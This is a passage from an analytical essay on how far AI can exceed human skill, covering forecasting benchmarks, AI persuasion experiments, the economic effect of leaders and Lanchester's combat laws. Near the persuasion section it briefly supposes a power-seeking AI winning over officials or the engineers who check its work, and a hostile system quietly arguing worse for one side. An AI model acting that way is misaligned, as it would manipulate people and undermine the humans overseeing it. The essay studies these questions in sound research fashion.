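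A coalition also needs enough independent players to form it. SearchBot scored 1.1 percent among six DORAs. Bakhtin and colleagues tried the same experiment with a much stronger program, first trained on human games, and it scored just 3.2 percent, so SearchBot's weakness probably wasn't the only reason for its low score. The DORAs shared habits that the outsider lacked, and it had nobody else to ally with. They had exchanged no messages and made no agreement to gang up on it.

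## Forecasting world events

Cicero did well at Diplomacy mostly by predicting what the other players would do and choosing good moves in response. Real politics also rewards prediction, but it has no fixed rules and nobody can replay it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned the doubt about headroom into a testable prediction. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but expect this to happen in relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they argue, even a perfect forecaster would make most of the remaining errors, because the events are partly random. They think that people are already "essentially near that limit", in a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes.

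Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple software. An AI system that only matched the best human forecasters would be consistent with this prediction, and only a clear lead would refute it.

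The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects AI to advance much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do, agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. Its main evidence is that people have repeatedly surpassed the best previous human forecasting. An observer in 1980 would have named professional pundits as the upper limit. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock then spent years collecting experts' predictions and found them barely more accurate than those of chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock went on to identify superforecasters, people with a proven record among the most accurate forecasters of world events. Teams of superforecasters and better ways of combining a crowd's forecasts followed. The group adds that humans evolved on the African savannah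 under no pressure to forecast as accurately as possible.

This history shows that earlier observers would have put the limit too low, but not how much room is left, since records can also approach a limit in smaller and smaller steps. Like Sotala's argument from the limits of the human brain, the argument from evolution doesn't show how much room there is in any particular task. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, and that the room for improvement in forecasting may not be very large.

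### What a perfect forecaster would score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who knows every outcome in advance scores 0.

Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster gives it a probability f. The forecaster's score will on average be

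p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which is the same for every forecaster. The term (f − p)² is the error the forecaster adds. If p is 0.9, a perfect forecaster says 90 percent and scores 0.09 on average, while one who says 80 percent averages 0.10.

Even a gap of 0.01 can change a decision, because the second forecaster thinks the event is twice as likely to fail as it really is. If the event is that a ceasefire holds, and a government keeps its troops ready whenever the risk of collapse is above 15 percent, the second forecast leads to the wrong decision every time. Over 100 independent questions like this one, the worse forecaster would still tie or win by luck about 7 percent of the time.

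Nobody can observe p for a single election, and its value depends on what the forecaster can find out. If a set of events all look like coin tosses to anyone who reads the national news, the irreducible error for those readers is 0.25. If local records show that half of the events have an 80 percent chance and the other half a 20 percent chance, the irreducible error falls to 0.16 for anyone who reads those records. An AI system that reads more could therefore beat people who make perfect use of what they know. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes its system working through official election results in Amharic to answer one question about Ethiopia.

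### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of violent incidents, and half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. ForecastBench reports accuracy as an index equal to 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The index figures below are Harford's from October 2026, and the Brier scores are approximate conversions of them.

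| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 50 percent every time | 50 | 0.25 |
| General language models without special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.14 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Knows every outcome | 100 | 0 |

Harford remarks that ordinary people and ordinary language models are much closer to the dart-throwing chimpanzees than to perfection, but a perfect score requires knowing every outcome in advance, which may be impossible. If every question had a true probability of 90 or 10 percent, the best possible forecaster would score 70, and superforecasters would already be almost there. If the true probabilities were 99 or 1 percent, the best possible score would be 90, and they would have plenty of room to improve. The index can't show which case is closer to the truth.

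In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 percent of the time. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with outperforming them.

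Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison a week later. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, and that the AI systems have since been answering different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although a large randomised trial had found that teams do better than individuals. This objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and was still gathering human forecasts when Harford wrote.

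Good Judgment also thinks the questions reward looking things up. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which calls for climate data more than political judgement. Some superforecasters had raised similar concerns earlier in the year. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one who said that with new AI systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

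A further objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Each market question comes with the market's own estimate from ten days before the forecasts are due, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, followed these prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a pure copier would score:

| Forecaster, market questions only | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
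| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Copying the newer price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries with enough results to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. Most AI systems would have done better by copying that price. Cassi's system scored higher than either kind of copying would have, so copying alone cannot explain its rank, though it may well start from the price and adjust it. The superforecasters saw the price too. The evidence that either Cassi's system or the superforecasters can beat the market is only moderate, because among 527 entries some will do well by luck. Dominus replies that other people had singled out these two before the test.

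If the superforecasters' lead over the market is real, the market's forecasts had room to improve, even though markets combine many people's opinions and traders lose money when they are wrong. On the same 57 questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The irreducible error was the same for both, so the difference of 0.017 would have to come from the market's mistakes. Its prices would then typically have been at least 13 percentage points away from the true probabilities.

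The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters beat both the market and the AI system, which relied heavily on the market and only matched it. In September 2025 the superforecasters correctly gave a cut a 100 percent chance when market prices implied a probability in the low nineties. One success like this proves little, because moving from 92 to 100 percent improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. There are also few decisions to test forecasters on, since the Federal Reserve usually sets rates only eight times a year.

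### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus has people and AI systems, called bots, answer the same new questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. It compares a team of ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, with a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Each team's forecast is usually the median of its members' forecasts.

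On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus compares the two teams by the score

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to the outcome that happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave to it. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
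| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significantly different from 0 (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave what happened a probability about 18 percent lower than the Pros did. By spring 2026 the gap was about 1 percent, and by summer it was too small to matter. In July 2026, Good Judgment could still answer the parity claim by pointing out that the Pros had won every published Metaculus contest by a large margin. The two latest contests don't support that argument.

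In spring the Pros were more accurate than the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but Metaculus found that the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on questions that asked for a number and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. This fits the suspicion that bots are strongest where data matter most, though the samples were small. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer.

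The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, and bots have risen quickly there too. In summer 2025 a simple bot that Metaculus had built around a general language model came 37th of 551 entrants. That rank overstates its skill, because it answered far more questions than most people did. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. Specialised systems have since done much better. Preseen's system came third in the spring 2026 cup, and on 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer cup. De Neufville calls these results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind.

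By December 2026, the best AI systems had roughly matched the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. AI had not yet clearly beaten a team of Pros or superforecasters in any contest, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not been proved wrong.

### How far ahead skill pays

Barak and Edelman argue that skill stops helping beyond some horizon, and simple rules of thumb then do just as well as sophisticated methods. They cite Tetlock's advice to avoid "clocklike" questions, which simple rules answer nearly as well as sophisticated methods, and "cloud-like" ones, which no method can answer. Effort improves forecasts on the questions in between.

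The edge of that zone can move as data and methods improve, and weather forecasting best shows how far. They use weather as their illustration, and Grace uses it as an example of a task in which AI probably could not predict much further ahead than people. If errors in measuring the atmosphere doubled every two days, measurements twice as precise would make forecasts useful for two days longer, and ten extra days would require measurements 32 times as precise. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that extending forecasts is harder than this, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each improvement in precision adds less time than the one before, and the total gain approaches a fixed limit. Meteorologists have usually put that limit at about two weeks for predicting the weather on a particular day.

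Machine learning has improved forecasts within that limit. Google DeepMind's GenCast was trained on decades of weather data and produces a set of possible 15-day forecasts in eight minutes. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues compared it with the leading system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which solves physics equations on a supercomputer. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 percent of 1,320 measures. There was evidently room to improve on the best system human experts had designed, but the test did not go beyond 15 days.

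In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They adjusted the starting atmospheric conditions for each forecast until it matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced GraphCast's errors ten days ahead by 86 percent on average, and its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days.

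Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the starting points were chosen using the later weather. The result shows that GraphCast could follow the real atmosphere for a month from a good enough starting point, but it doesn't show that anyone could measure one. Part of the gain came from cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting points into another model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 percent, at four days. Selz and Craig had found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. If GraphCast shares this fault, it may make the atmosphere seem more predictable than it is.

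Grace's guess has held up so far. Within roughly the old two-week limit, AI has made forecasts better and produces them with far less computing power. That limit is less certain than it was, but no working system has gone far beyond it.

Politics differs from the weather in ways that could make its forecasting horizon shorter or longer. It has no known equations and few repeated cases to learn from, and unlike the weather, people react to forecasts. But someone with power can make the future more predictable by controlling it, for example by arresting a rival before an election. The Metaculus and ForecastBench results provide little evidence on any of this, because most of their questions resolve within months, while Barak and Edelman's claim is about strategies that take years.

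Their argument also doesn't address speed. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a person's week of research in half an hour. An AI that adapted as quickly as Sotala imagined could get a new forecast every morning, while its opponent waited weeks for a panel of superforecasters. That would be an advantage even if each forecast were only as good as the panel's.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

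In chess, programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. If forecasting is like that, the bots' scores on Metaculus should soon become clearly positive. If the best people are near the irreducible error, the scores should settle around zero however much AI improves at other things.

Two results close to zero are not enough to tell which of these possibilities is right, and the change from spring to summer could easily have been due to chance. A small lead would also take a long time to detect. The margin of error in the spring contest implies that the two teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. If the bots were 2 points better on average, Metaculus would need about 650 questions to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The spring contest had 99 questions that both teams answered.

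The pace of improvement suggests that AI will overtake the best human forecasters. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute extended its trend line and projected parity in November 2026, a few months later than the date in its own announcement. In a survey it published in February 2026, the typical superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the typical expert by 2030. AI forecasters still make mistakes that their builders can probably fix. De Neufville reports that they fail to read some web pages that people can read, apply probability incorrectly and are sometimes too confident.

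Combining forecasts offers another test, because nothing can improve on average on a forecaster who is already at the ceiling for the information available. Suppose a human and an AI system each make errors with an average square of v, and that their errors have a correlation of r. The average of their two forecasts then has a squared error of

v(1 + r) / 2

If two forecasters are each typically 10 percentage points off the true probability and their errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts cuts the avoidable part of the Brier score from 0.01 to 0.005. If they make the same errors, averaging doesn't help. A gain from averaging therefore proves that there was room to improve, but no gain could mean either that the forecasters are near the best possible accuracy or that they make the same errors.

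Some combinations have improved accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which 991 people became 24 to 28 percent more accurate with help from GPT-4 Turbo, but they were not elite forecasters, so they had more room to improve. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a harder case. On questions from busy prediction markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the system supplied something the price lacked.

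A mixture of the two Metaculus teams' forecasts would have gained much less. The teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question in spring 2026, down from 42 in the second quarter of 2025. When two forecasts are that close, averaging them can add less than one point to their mean score, so the mixture would have been about level with the Pros.

This agreement is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because two independent teams that were both close to the true probabilities would also be close to each other. But the teams were not fully independent. They read much of the same news, and top human forecasters now use AI for research, so they may also share mistakes.

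Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single surprise may be bad luck, but forecasters who err in the same direction every year could reduce their error by correcting for it.

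The evidence suggests that AI is overtaking human forecasters more than that it is reaching a limit, though its lead is probably small on short-term questions like those on Metaculus. There may be more room above human ability in other kinds of forecast, which matter more for strategy. Someone choosing a policy, for example, needs to know what would happen if they adopted it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

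Such forecasts are hard to check, because only one of the possible policies is ever tried. The institute has therefore begun using Freeciv, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

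## Politics, from persuading voters to leading states

Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Barak and Edelman also doubt that a clever machine could manipulate people at will. They point out that greater intelligence helps very little in talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

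The comparison is weaker than it looks because adults, unlike dogs, can follow an argument, which gives a clever speaker more ways to persuade them. The AI Futures Project replies, much as it did about forecasting, that someone who had only seen their own village would not have predicted a Steve Jobs or a Ronald Reagan.

It would be unethical to run an experiment that talked people into seriously harming themselves, so the evidence is about milder things, such as changing an opinion, signing a petition or giving away a pound. This evidence is a better test of the general idea that people are already nearly as persuasive as possible than of the exact prediction.

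### What human campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters, and researchers compare their choices with those of similar voters it did not contact. The best estimate of the effect of letters, phone calls and doorstep visits on people's choice of candidate in American general elections was zero. The best estimate for television and online advertising was also zero, but it was based on less evidence.

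Kalla and Broockman think this result arises because party labels settle most people's choice, and because by polling day voters have already heard everything they care to remember. Rival campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain it, since the opponent doesn't know which voters are in which group and so cannot aim its reply at only one of them. Campaign contact did work in primaries and in votes on single issues, where there are no party labels to follow. It also worked many months before a general election, but the effect faded before anyone voted.

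One useful exception was Working America, a canvassing organisation that ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voter responded, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. So ordinary campaigns had left some room for improvement, but the gain came from choosing voters better rather than from more persuasive conversations.

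The first large test of AI in a national election found a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Like canvassers, chatbots were much more persuasive without party labels, with an effect of over 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts vote to legalise psychedelic drugs.

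A shift of two or three points is more than political advertising usually achieves, but it was a shift in how warmly people felt towards a candidate, not in how they voted. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they did not hear from the other side in the same conversation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from British adults who had discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Opinion moved 9.4 points further with a typical version of the AI than with no persuasion.

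Larger models were more persuasive, but persuasiveness rose slowly with size. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, so one more point would take roughly four times as much computing. Among models that a company had trained further itself, size made no reliable difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

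Training aimed at persuasion helped small models most. The researchers trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, another model wrote at least twelve possible replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o.

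The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Appeals to people's moral values did worse than either. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found no clear gain from tailoring messages. They also found none from interaction, but in the much larger British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message.

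The AI gave people many reasons, some of them false, which doesn't look much like a master manipulator finding each person's weak spot. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that about 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

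### Debaters and canvassers against AI

Unlike these experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. The table shows how much opinions changed in the first three experiments, compared with the change after a chat about something other than politics.

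| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | chose the issues, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
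| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | about 8 more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 |
| AI | an instruction to supply information | about 13 |

The humans had a financial incentive to do well. The top four in each expert group won prizes of £250 to £1,000, and debaters earned more per conversation the closer their results came to the AI's. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It made them use more facts, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance.

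Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups. The most persuasive human had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same two experiments.

A narrow spread in people's performance is poor evidence of a low ceiling. Within each human group, individuals' effects had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, but the AI's lead over the debaters was more than six times that. Someone who had studied only these people might have wrongly concluded that skill barely matters in a short political conversation and that the debaters were close to the ceiling.

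The AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and slowed its replies to about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked the change in opinion.

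Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this as partial support, because the best people were as persuasive as the AI at equal length. But speed counts as room above human ability here, as it does in StarCraft II. The slowed-down AI's performance isn't the upper limit for short messages either, because nobody had trained it to be as persuasive as possible in 55 words.

A fairer objection is that the rules also slowed the humans down, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A team with a library of ready-made answers, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, might have narrowed the gap somewhat. The canvassers were also working in text, though much of their experience was in talking to people. People the listener already trusts, such as doctors and friends, may be more persuasive than any of these strangers.

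### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters little to a campaign if nobody acts on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

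The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't get the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

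Most of the people whose opinions changed had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Getting sympathisers to act is valuable in politics, where turnout can decide an election, but it is nearly the opposite of getting people to act against their interests.

The closest test of the prediction was the fourth experiment in the series with debaters. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years, and each received £140 an hour. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

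The AI was more than three times as good as professionals at getting people to act against their self-interest, if self-interest is defined as narrowly as possible. But a donor who cares about children may be glad to have given, and few people would miss a pound. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the website LessWrong, counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that have failed or soon will. That is a fair reading of the text experiments for persuasion in general, but nobody has shown that the prediction fails for large sacrifices that people would regret.

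### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points. When the donors received a new bonus four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

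This fading matters less to a campaign, which needs an effect to last only until people vote and could hold its conversations in the final week. In general elections, however, that is also when human contact stopped working. Someone who wanted to change a country's politics permanently would have to keep talking to people.

Simple arithmetic suggests what repetition might add. Suppose each conversation moves a person by e points and a fraction r of the effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total approaches

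e / (1 − r)

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Suppose each conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 40 percent of the total shift remains a month later. With a conversation every month, opinion would eventually be about 17 points from where it began just after each conversation, and about 7 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It may not, since people get bored and will have heard many of the arguments already, but nobody has tested this over many months.

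### Close races, and AI on both sides

A tiny effect per person can decide a close race. Suppose five million people vote and one candidate trails by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two votes, so about 12,500 switches would be enough. If one conversation in fifty changes a vote, the campaign needs 625,000 conversations, or one for every eight voters. If only one in five hundred does, it needs 6.25 million, which is more than the number of voters.

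Getting people to listen is the hard part. Participants in the contest with debaters received about £12 an hour, so their time cost nearly £3 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Unpaid voters can close the chat, whereas a chess player who doesn't like the position has to play on or lose. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated from simulations that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

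At those prices, the 12,500 votes would cost $600,000 to $925,000 with AI and $1.25 million without. The discount is useful but doesn't give a campaign a new kind of power, because a rival with twice the money could still win more votes through traditional persuasion. However, the $100 figure is hard to reconcile with Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero. If traditional persuasion does nothing in a general election, no amount of spending on it will win votes, and an AI with even a small effect would have a much larger advantage. The estimate also predates the contests with experts, and better models or easier ways to reach voters would lower the price.

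Opponents can use AI too. If two campaigns have equally persuasive systems, the number of votes that one gains from the other is roughly

e × (n₁ − n₂)

where e is the chance that a conversation changes a vote, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of conversations each campaign holds. Equal reach gives no gain to either, however good the systems become. A better system on one side would break the tie, but so would more money, volunteers or access to voters. The formula assumes that opposing conversations simply cancel, which is a guess, because the experiments above let people hear from only one persuader in each conversation.

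Equal access to AI doesn't remove every advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same few systems, power may pass to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. A hostile system that many rival campaigns trusted would have similar power, since it could help one side win by arguing slightly worse for the other. Barak and Edelman suggest that people could defend themselves against a hostile AI by using AI of their own, but this would fail if their own AI were the hostile one.

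An AI that wanted power might need to win over only a minister, a general, or the engineers who check its work, rather than millions of voters. The experiments measure average effects on strangers, so they cannot show whether a system could persuade one particular official over a year of daily conversations, when that official has colleagues to consult and a lot to lose.

### How much a leader matters

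Persuasion can win someone an office, but greater skill gives a leader a strategic advantage only if it makes a difference in governing. Barak and Edelman doubt that it makes much difference, citing test scores for politicians and chief executives. Among Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests, mayors scored about 0.6 standard deviations above average, members of parliament 0.7 and doctors 1.2. They argue that if the skill those tests measure were the key to leading a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

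This shows what gets people elected, not what a more able person would do in office. Voters choose politicians for their party, their views and how familiar they seem, and very able people may prefer other careers. Barak and Edelman have a better argument for companies because, unlike voters, companies pay their leaders so much that they should be willing to pay for more intelligence if it helped.

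The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested the effect of leaders more directly in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). Governments often change because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth under successive leaders can confuse cause and effect. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more around these deaths than at other times.

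One study estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. After twenty years, that would make an economy about a third larger than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strong in autocracies, but the study found no clear effect in democracies, where parliaments, courts and parties limit what one person can do.

A single country's record would hardly reveal this. Suppose chance makes annual growth vary with a standard deviation of σ, and differences between leaders add a standard deviation of q. If a successor's quality is unrelated to the predecessor's, the change in average growth from the five years before a death to the five years after has a variance of

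2σ²/5 + 2q²

With σ = 5 percentage points and q = 1.5, the first term is 10 and the second is 4.5. The typical change is then about 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 if leaders made no difference. After one leader's death, nobody could tell whether the new leader or luck caused the change, but over 57 deaths the extra variation is just large enough to detect. Political outcomes can therefore be very noisy and still depend a good deal on who is in charge.

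It is unclear how much of this difference comes from skill. A ruler who loots the treasury lowers growth but may still be capable, and one who starts a ruinous war may have wanted something other than growth. The worst leaders may also account for most of the variation. If so, a decent and competent ruler already gets most of the possible benefit by avoiding disasters, and a superhuman one would add little, as with Grace's fork. Raising growth also differs from outmanoeuvring rivals, who can combine against a leader as players can in Diplomacy.

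In an autocracy, where one person's decisions can change a country's growth by this much, an adviser whom that person trusts could have great influence without persuading any voters. In a democracy, the adviser would also have to get past a parliament, the courts and the next election.

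## War, where skill is set against numbers

A chess engine can start without a rook and still beat most people in fast games. The equivalent question in war is how much better a small army must be to beat a large one. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple answers. His equations describe only how fast two forces destroy each other, leaving out terrain, morale and surprise.

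### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose a red force has R units and a green force has G. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. If all of them can see and aim at the enemy, the losses are

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows that the quantity

rR² − gG²

then stays constant throughout the battle. Red wins if it is positive, and green wins if it is negative. Numbers are squared because they help in two ways. A larger force fires more shots, and each unit it loses is a smaller fraction of the whole. If red outnumbers green three to one, green breaks even only when each of its units is nine times as effective.

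The second law covers forces that cannot aim, such as artillery shelling a wood where the enemy is hiding. A shell is more likely to hit something if more of the enemy are in the wood, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

dR/dt = −gGR and dG/dt = −rRG

Under the linear law, the constant quantity is rR − gG, so a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness. Lanchester applied the same law to hand-to-hand fighting, where the larger side's soldiers cannot all fight at once. At odds of ten to one, the square law requires a hundredfold advantage in effectiveness and the linear law a tenfold one.

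Tactics can change these requirements. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units and green's are three times as effective. Red wins a single open battle, because four is more than three. But if green can catch the two halves of the red force one after the other, green destroys both and still has 58 percent of its own units. In general, a force outnumbered k to one that fights the enemy in N equal groups, one at a time, needs an advantage per unit of

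k² / N

If red outnumbers green three to one, green needs soldiers and weapons nine times as effective as red's to break even. If green splits red into three groups, it needs them to be only three times as effective. If it splits red into nine, it could break even with soldiers and weapons no better than red's. That gain would come from command alone, but it depends on red's groups staying apart while green destroys them one at a time.

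### How well the laws fit

Recorded battles don't closely follow either Lanchester's square law or his linear law. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, tested both laws on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944. She estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law, and got −0.59. An earlier study of battles between 1618 and 1905 had also found negative values. Taken literally, a negative value would mean that soldiers become deadlier as their own side takes casualties. The ratio of the two sides' numbers was also a poor predictor of who won.

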